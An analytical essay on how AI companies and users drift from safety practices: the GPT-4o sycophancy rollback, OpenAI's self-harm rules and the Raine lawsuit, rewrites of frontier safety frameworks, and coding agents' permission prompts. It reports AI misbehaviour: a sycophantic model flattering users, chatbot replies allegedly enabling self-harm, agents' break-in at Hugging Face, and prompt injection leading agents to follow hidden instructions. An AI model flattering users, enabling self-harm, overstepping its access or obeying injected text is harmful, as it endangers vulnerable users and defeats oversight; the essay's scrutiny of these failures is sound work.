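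OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked like an improvement. The changes resemble the adjustments in Iraq, which were each reasonable but became dangerous in combination. But OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before releasing it, so the combination alone does not explain why the fault reached the public.

The combined model did well on nearly everything OpenAI measured:

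- Automated tests of skills such as math and coding, and of chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- OpenAI reported no failures in its safety tests, which could block a release. Most of them dealt with malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.

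OpenAI has experienced staff spend time talking to each new version, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them were less happy with the model and reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy.

No release test measured sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favorable numbers and launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

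The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were in a similar position. They had a worry based on experience that they could not quantify, while the available numbers measured something else. The stakes were very different, though, and OpenAI could reverse its decision. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

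In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin" but praised the second, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behavior problems, including deception and unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to the judgment of hands-on testers. These changes are substantial, and because they followed a safety finding, they count as learning by the timing test that Barkett and colleagues suggest.

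OpenAI's published rules set a fixed standard that discouraged sycophancy, but nothing in the release process checked for it, and OpenAI based its decision on a trial of how much users liked the new version. It later responded to the problem by restoring the previous version. If earlier updates had each made GPT-4o a little more flattering, this would have undone only the last step. Neither of OpenAI's explanations includes measurements of flattery across the five updates, so outsiders cannot tell whether it jumped suddenly in April's version or had grown gradually until everyone noticed.

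### The rules on self-harm

Changes to OpenAI's written rules on self-harm are easier to trace, because much of the text is public. Since May 2024 the rules have been part of the Model Spec, a document on how the company wants its models to behave. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI weakened them twice before Adam Raine died. The table compares the wording of the rules with the allegation. The 2022 and 2024 wording is quoted from the complaint.

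| Rules | Wording | What Edelson PC alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule to keep users engaged |
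| Model Spec, February 2025 | ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and should "never change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and merely urged caution |

The allegation about 2022 goes beyond the text of the July 2022 guidelines. Fortune (2023) independently described the guidelines and confirmed that ChatGPT was supposed to decline inappropriate requests. But a rule against content that promotes or depicts self-harm does not specify what the chatbot should do when someone tells it they feel suicidal.

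The date of the change is also in dispute. In August 2025, on the day Adam's parents first sued, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond with empathy. If so, the Model Spec of May 2024 described what the models already did. Edelson PC stresses that the Spec came out five days before GPT-4o, which is very little time to retrain a model. *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) also presented the Spec as a first draft. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the earlier date, and records of its training instructions would settle the question.

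OpenAI's rules from February 2025 are public and include an example in which a user asks about painless ways to die (OpenAI, 2025). The approved response declines, expresses sympathy and gives a crisis line. ChatGPT was therefore still supposed to refuse requests for methods, whichever list they appeared on. The complaint is inconsistent on this point, since another passage alleges that the Model Spec commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests.

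Edelson PC's claim about the instruction to stay in the conversation is better supported. The February rules classed a reply that changed the subject as a violation. They also rejected a reply in which the chatbot said it was not a therapist, encouraged the user to find one and named a crisis line to contact meanwhile. Seven months later, in an open letter that the complaint cites, a group of clinicians recommended something close to that rejected reply. They wanted ChatGPT to say immediately that it was not human and could not provide the support the user needed, and to direct the user to people who could.

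One argument for OpenAI's approach is that someone who finally admits to suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't answer that" may not bring them up again. OpenAI may have changed the rule because it learned that flat refusals did harm, or because it wanted to keep people talking. The wording fits both explanations.

Whatever the motive, the change made the rule harder to test. A tester can see at once whether a chatbot has refused, but can't as easily judge whether it has stayed supportive, without encouraging self-harm, through hundreds of messages. Even a small error rate matters in such long conversations. If a model handles 99 percent of dangerous messages well, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in 100 such messages is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

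In practice the errors are not independent. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2025 post that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." Edelson PC points to test results that OpenAI published that month with the newer GPT-5. GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single questions, but scored 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds of conversation. The multi-round test was newer and may also have contained harder cases, so length might not account for the whole difference.

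OpenAI told the model not to leave a conversation about self-harm, but apparently judged the model's safety mainly on single questions. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that many people now went to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Single-question tests may have been adequate for a product that mostly helped with homework. They became less adequate as conversations grew longer and more personal, without anyone at OpenAI having to loosen them, which is the kind of change Rasmussen warned about.

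OpenAI seems to have judged the February revision against the previous version. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) described the revision as building on the May 2024 foundations and on experience applying them. The company said it aimed to let users customize the models and explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm. These general aims do not explain the wording on self-harm.

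### The Raine case

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign and offered to help him write a note. Edelson PC says he went from a few dozen messages a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, and the firm attributes the increase to the February rules. The timing alone is weak evidence for that, because his distress was deepening and OpenAI was updating the model over the same months. The sycophantic update cannot have played a part, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died.

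Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that the October 2025 complaint also changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. In the terms used for Challenger, the parents' lawyers now allege calculation rather than drift. They would need to show that OpenAI's leaders knew the new rules endangered users and adopted them anyway. The public record includes the dates of the rule changes but little about what those leaders believed.

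In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had also told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company argued that he had misused the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also invoked Section 230, a US law that largely protects online platforms from lawsuits.

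Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer "disturbing". According to PC Gamer, he told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The February rules support him to some extent. They included instructions for talking with suicidal users, so OpenAI evidently expected such conversations, whatever its terms of use prohibited.

The 100 referrals and the harmful replies could both be real. A chatbot that mentions a crisis line and then carries on for hours meets the February rule's requirement to provide resources, but it may break the requirement not to enable self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The full transcripts would show how the replies changed as the conversations went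 on.

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the case with similar ones against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These steps were procedural, and the allegations remain unproven. Lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expect the court to add them to the group.

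### User approval and engagement

The lawsuits accuse OpenAI of designing GPT-4o for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use it. Edelson PC says OpenAI saw refusals as an interruption that shortened use. The state attorneys general make a similar charge about the model's flattery and imitation of human emotion. OpenAI denies it, and wrote in August 2025 that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it did not measure success by time spent.

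User approval is a different measure from time spent, and for approval OpenAI's own account is enough to establish a gradient. OpenAI used approval both to train the April update, through the thumbs-up signal, and to decide its release, through the A/B test. The A/B test could not be an independent check on the training, because a model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. Hands-on testers were the one check that did not depend on user approval, and OpenAI overrode them.

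No similar evidence is public for the self-harm rules. The instruction to keep talking would tend to lengthen conversations, but a company might have written it without considering engagement, for the reasons a counselor would give. Internal messages from 2024 about why OpenAI changed the rule would be better evidence of its motive than the rule itself.

After the April update and the first lawsuit, pressure against the drift grew stronger. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. According to its post on sensitive conversations, it later added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for every new model. It also taught ChatGPT to carry safety-relevant facts forward so that it can respond more cautiously later. Liability probably played a part, since the October 2025 *Model Spec* lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational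 harm among the company's goals.

User approval soon pushed OpenAI to loosen its restrictions again. On October 14, 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, and that this had made it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He wrote that the company had now mitigated the serious issues and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." He added that a new version would behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o, though "not because we are usage-maxxing".

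Altman compared the change with the restrictive ChatGPT of the preceding weeks, so it looked like a return to normal. Edelson PC compares it with the refusal rule of 2022, which OpenAI has not restored. By that comparison, it is a third loosening. Test results from before and after the change would be a better guide than either comparison, especially for long conversations, where GPT-4o had done worst. OpenAI had used multi-turn tests since at least August 2025, but in February 2026, four months after Altman's post, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) still described its simulations of extended mental health conversations as new.

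## How AI companies rewrote their own safety frameworks, 2023–2026

OpenAI's rules on self-harm controlled what ChatGPT could write, while a safety framework governs the earlier decision of whether a company may build or release a model at all. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a year. Anthropic has since revised its framework eight times and still listed July's version 3.4 as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Because these texts are public and dated, outsiders can use the timing test proposed by Barkett and colleagues to check whether revisions follow safety findings or competitive events.

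### Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic built its first policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to give real help with making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

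The table shows the main changes before 2026, from the log in Anthropic's current policy.

| Date | Earlier rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessment after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Frequent deadlines crowded out thorough testing |
| October 2024 | Tests must leave a sixfold buffer in scale below a danger threshold | Informal estimates of how close a model is | Nobody could yet predict a precise buffer |
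| October 2024 | A model able to survive and copy itself unaided triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more evaluation | That level of ability did not require stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | No threshold for AI research | A threshold for models that greatly speed up AI development | Progress could outpace safety testing |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
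| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider | Few employees could steal a model, so the risk hardly changes |

The threshold for AI research made Anthropic's policy stricter. Another change from October 2024 also made it stricter by requiring the company to argue that a model was well short of a threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

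Two of the looser rules followed a review of Anthropic's own compliance, the results of which are on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The three-day delay was trivial, and few companies would have published it. But after judging that these lapses posed minimal risk, Anthropic brought its procedure into line with its practice by lengthening the interval between evaluations and dropping the buffer.

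The two rules had also worked together. Anthropic tested again whenever a model's scale had grown fourfold, so a sixfold buffer made it unlikely that a model would cross a threshold between tests. A longer interval would, if anything, require a larger buffer. Each change had a sensible reason, but Anthropic did not discuss the changes' combined effect in its log.

Anthropic made the May 2025 change on insiders in the same month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Its argument for the change is plausible for biological weapons, where the main danger is that many users get around the filters. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic having found part of the standard too hard to meet just as it came into force.

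### The February 2026 rewrite

Until 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its safety framework replaced this promise with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and a list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

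The gap between the lists is widest for models that could automate AI research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not steal such a model and that even the company's chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of the model's alignment, and published reports on each.

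Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on the same day:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before they ended.
- Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
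- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible."

The policy itself also argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the same words are still in the July version.

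Anthropic pointed out that it could have kept its old promise to pause in name by making the higher safety levels easy to meet. An open rewrite is better, because readers can see what changed. But the promise mattered only if Anthropic could not build adequate safeguards in time. The company withdrew the promise because that had become likely, which is when outsiders would most have wanted it. Anthropic's defense depends on whether a unilateral pause would make the world less safe. The company argued that it would, but gave no evidence.

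The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, and it promised to try not to weaken goals just because it could not achieve them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one goal almost three months early by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. An April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. In July, Anthropic committed to disclosing every redaction in its public Risk Reports, but it also stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all regular staff, citing the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth.

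### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under its first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk after safeguards and could release the model only if the rating was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI instead rates the model's capability, then judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models.

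That comparison overstates the change, because a very capable model with good safeguards could also have received a medium rating under the old system. OpenAI did give up a single post-safeguard rating that outsiders could compare across models.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described its aims as a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for minimizing them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category because, it said, persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. It planned to handle persuasion through terms of use and monitoring. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, objected that OpenAI's former "Critical" threshold covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Such a model would seem to pose a risk of severe harm. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,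 credited the revision with covering misaligned models used inside the company, which the old text had barely addressed, but complained that it set no required level of confidence in safeguards.

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, adding recommended security levels and an approach to models that deceive their developers. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, citing its own research on the subject. Both companies faced much the same competition, so competition alone cannot explain either decision.

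*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much OpenAI's new text obliges the company to do. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object or document makes easy or hard for people, to sort the framework's provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. It also compares the framework's coverage with a large catalog of AI risks compiled at MIT. The paper finds that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages the release of models with a moderate capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

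The method is useful because other researchers can repeat it on any company's framework and on successive versions, but it measures only the text. A company may do much more than its framework requires, and OpenAI does run most of the tests it describes. The finding matters for drift because, as with outside testing, a company can drop an optional step without breaking a rule.

### Clauses about rivals

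Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By 2025, a footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Since February 2026, Anthropic's only firm promises to delay a model have depended on its rivals.

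In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause, under which it may lower its requirements in a capability area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind similarly warns in its framework that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether others do.

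Such a clause can spread one company's weaker safeguards to the rest of the industry. Suppose four companies have safeguards that stop 95 percent of attempts to misuse their models, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that stops only 50 percent. Each of the four can then argue that weakening its own safeguards to 60 percent would add little risk, because attackers already have an easier option in the fifth model. Each argument is reasonable on its own, but once all four companies have acted on it, the fifth can no longer solve the problem by strengthening its safeguards, because attackers would move to one of the other models, and so it has less reason to strengthen them.

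Anthropic's version makes it easier to escape a delay than to trigger one. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must match them. Neither situation covers a close race in which one of those competitors has weak safeguards. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be only about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

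In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. It described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause, but that freedom does not give outsiders a commitment they can hold the company to.

Stricter safety practices can also spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Anthropic also reports that some competitors adopted filters for biological weapons similar to its own. Its policy commits it to a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not to hold back a model in the meantime.

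### When models reached the thresholds

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026 and went on to release it. The company's April 2025 framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough. The framework also required OpenAI to halt further development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but left that standard to be defined later. Anthropic had likewise left its higher safety levels largely undefined. Both choices were understandable, because nobody knew in advance what such models would be like, but they meant that the companies would write their most important requirements when commercial pressure to release was highest.

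It is unclear whether the 2023 framework would have blocked GPT-6 Astra, because that would have depended on the model's rating after safeguards, and OpenAI no longer gives that rating.

In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into a lower level, at which a model could automate entry-level research, and an upper level, at which it would dramatically speed up progress. On February 10, 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling out that level was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework dropped the lower level. The new version covered the risk of sabotage by such models under a separate threshold, and kept a research threshold for a model that could compress two years of progress into one.

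Readers could take that to mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double because twice as much research work would not necessarily make progress twice as fast. In the policy's example, effective scale, which combines computing power with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

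Anthropic revised the threshold again on July 8. Under the new text, the threshold is not met if AI only brings progress back to its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. The company said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize." This is a fair reason, and Anthropic can also now declare the threshold met because it expects a doubling, before one has occurred. But both 2026 revisions ruled out a reading that would have made the threshold easier to meet, at a time when the models were getting close to it.

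Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the threshold had changed. The public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, described as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

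METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both the public and private versions of the report. It had already reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. It calculated that one indicator in the private version implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

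The public version accurately described 1.97 as "less than two," and most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward the view that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. But the public version left out how close the call was. NASA's headquarters lost similar information when Marshall shortened an 18-page analysis of the O-rings to a single page. In Anthropic's case, an outside reviewer saw the full version and could publish a partial correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

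That broader assessment estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement that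 the company had met the threshold.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it crossed a threshold for dramatic acceleration without the required safeguards in place. The current policy requires it to carry out its own list of plans and obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. According to the filing, Anthropic was "evaluating the implications". Nine months after the rewrite, the company had reached the kind of threshold affected by the change.

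### Learning or normalization

Barkett and colleagues would look at the content of revisions as well as their timing. They would expect a company that is learning to strengthen its thresholds or qualify them more carefully, and a company that is normalizing risk to make its wording more permissive and further entrench clauses about rivals. The table applies the timing test to seven revisions.

| Date | Revision | Direction | What came before | Timing suggests |
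|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests less often and drops the buffer | Looser | A review found late and incomplete tests | Partly learning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause about rivals and drops persuasion | Looser | Stronger competition, including from DeepSeek | Normalization |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows protection against insiders | Looser | ASL-3 was about to apply for the first time | Unclear |
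| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds manipulation | Tighter | Its own research | Learning |
| February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause and adds Risk Reports | Mixed | Ambiguous tests, slow regulation and fear of careless rivals | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its AI research threshold | Looser | Internal debate over measurement | Unclear |
| August 2026 | OpenAI begins to replace its framework | Not yet known | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Learning |

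The table shows that these companies have not simply loosened their rules year after year. Rivals have also played a growing role in the texts, from an emergency exception in 2023 to a central part of Anthropic's reasoning in 2026. This trend is the best evidence here for normalization because it spans several versions and doesn't depend on the date of any one revision.

The dates of the revisions are weaker evidence of what caused them. If rivals released notable models at random, twice a month on average, about 86 percent of revisions would follow a release within 30 days (1 − e⁻²), even if competition had influenced none of them. Safety findings are also frequent, so someone who wants to attribute a revision to learning can usually find one that came shortly before it. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the list of events and the time window before looking at the revisions, and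 two people would classify each change without knowing its date.

The prediction about thresholds also has a problem, because Barkett and colleagues count a qualified threshold as a sign of learning, but a qualification can make a threshold harder to reach, as Anthropic's did in July. Four of the seven entries rest partly on the company's own account of why it acted, and a company that was normalizing risk would sincerely believe the same account.

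Internal drafts would help more than a longer table because they could show when Anthropic's staff proposed narrowing the research threshold. If staff proposed it before anyone knew how close the next model was to the threshold, the change probably reflected learning. If they had already seen that model's results, an investigator would want to know whether anyone had asked what the old wording required.

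## Coding agents: users and companies that stop checking

Safety frameworks bind the companies that develop models, but the people who use the models make their own safety decisions every day, usually without one. Programmers were the first to let models act for them on a large scale, through coding agents, which can edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent activity that Anthropic saw from customers who build on its models, according to its *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026).

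### How an agent asks permission

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A programmer who wanted a bug fixed might have to approve a file edit, then a test run, then the installation of a missing package.

Users can avoid these requests by clicking "don't ask again", by writing a rule that allows certain commands, or by turning off every check. Automatic approval removes a person's chance to stop a harmful action before it happens. The user can still interrupt the agent or inspect its work afterward, but that is little help if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

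Even a narrow approval can permit a lot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most commercial products show only the raw command, and that "always allow" options quietly widen what the user trusts.

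Agents also read material written by strangers, such as web pages and code. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user.

### Rehberger's argument and Willison's habits

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to the AI industry in an essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies treat model output as reliable even though models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, and that they gradually drop human oversight because most actions turn out well. He wrote that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison 2025).

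A clean record can mislead many people at once. Suppose each session with an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious loss. A programmer who runs 1,000 sessions has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing one (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and will probably conclude that the agent is safe. Among 100,000 such programmers, about 9,500 would suffer at least one serious loss. Past sessions are an even poorer guide to the risk of prompt injection, which can jump when an attacker finds a method that works.

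Models have become better at resisting such attacks since Rehberger wrote. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with an automated check on their actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check, 5.8 percent of attempts succeeded. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attackers who target current models may succeed more often.

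In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison extended the argument to individual users, including himself. He expected a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. He said that he and many others run agents with almost unlimited access to their computers, and that each time nothing gets wiped, he thinks "oh, it's fine".

Willison recorded how his own habits changed over about a year. His original "golden rule", quoted in the blog post *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, was to commit no code that he could not explain to somebody else. In October 2025, he suspected that a key skill was sensing when close review was unnecessary, and added, "This feels deeply uncomfortable!" By May 2026, he no longer reviewed every line, even in important software, because the agents had become more reliable. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering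 are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) called this convergence with careless programming disturbing. At the end of August, he wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change.

This is a rare case in this field of a written limit followed by dated steps away from it. The steps could still reflect learning rather than drift, since good tests catch faults that someone reading the code misses. Comparing the number of faults in his software before and after the change would give better evidence than his comfort with the new practice.

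### How checking changes with experience

Three sets of measurements compare people who are new to agents, or to a task, with people who are used to them. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, covered Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the command did nothing.

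*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agent-written changes to public software projects over seven months of 2025. A project normally accepts a change only after such a review.

| Measure | At first | With experience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% | Anthropic |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% | Anthropic |
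| Dangerous commands that testers caught | About 17% | About 5%, after 50 or more requests | Anthropic |
| Agent-written changes that reviewers approved | 27.9% | 42.4% | Yu and colleagues |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | Yu and colleagues |

The experiment is the most direct evidence of inattention, because the testers faced a command they should have refused. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, up from the 93 percent it reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But the approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people read the requests. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them.

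The testers caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Even early in a session they caught about 17 percent, so fatigue weakened a check that was already poor. Some of the later decline may also have come from selection, if the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was using the result to justify a new product setting.

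Yu and colleagues think the reviewers they studied stopped looking closely. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall. Agent-written changes did not get smaller either. But the agents received updates during those months and may have written better code, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Better code could explain both the rise in approvals and the drop in comments, even if the reviewers were as careful as ever. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests that reviewers had a growing backlog.

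Two surveys found that many people know they do not check coding agents closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among those who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved them by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" canceled out the time agents were supposed to save.

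*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 percent of 203 developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 percent. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

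Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who take more risks may also have, or hear about, more problems, so the gap does not show that hearing about problems makes people careless.

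### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic interprets its February figures more favorably. Experienced users approve more automatically, but they also interrupt more often, which the company took as a sign of "active monitoring". On this view, instead of approving each step, they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

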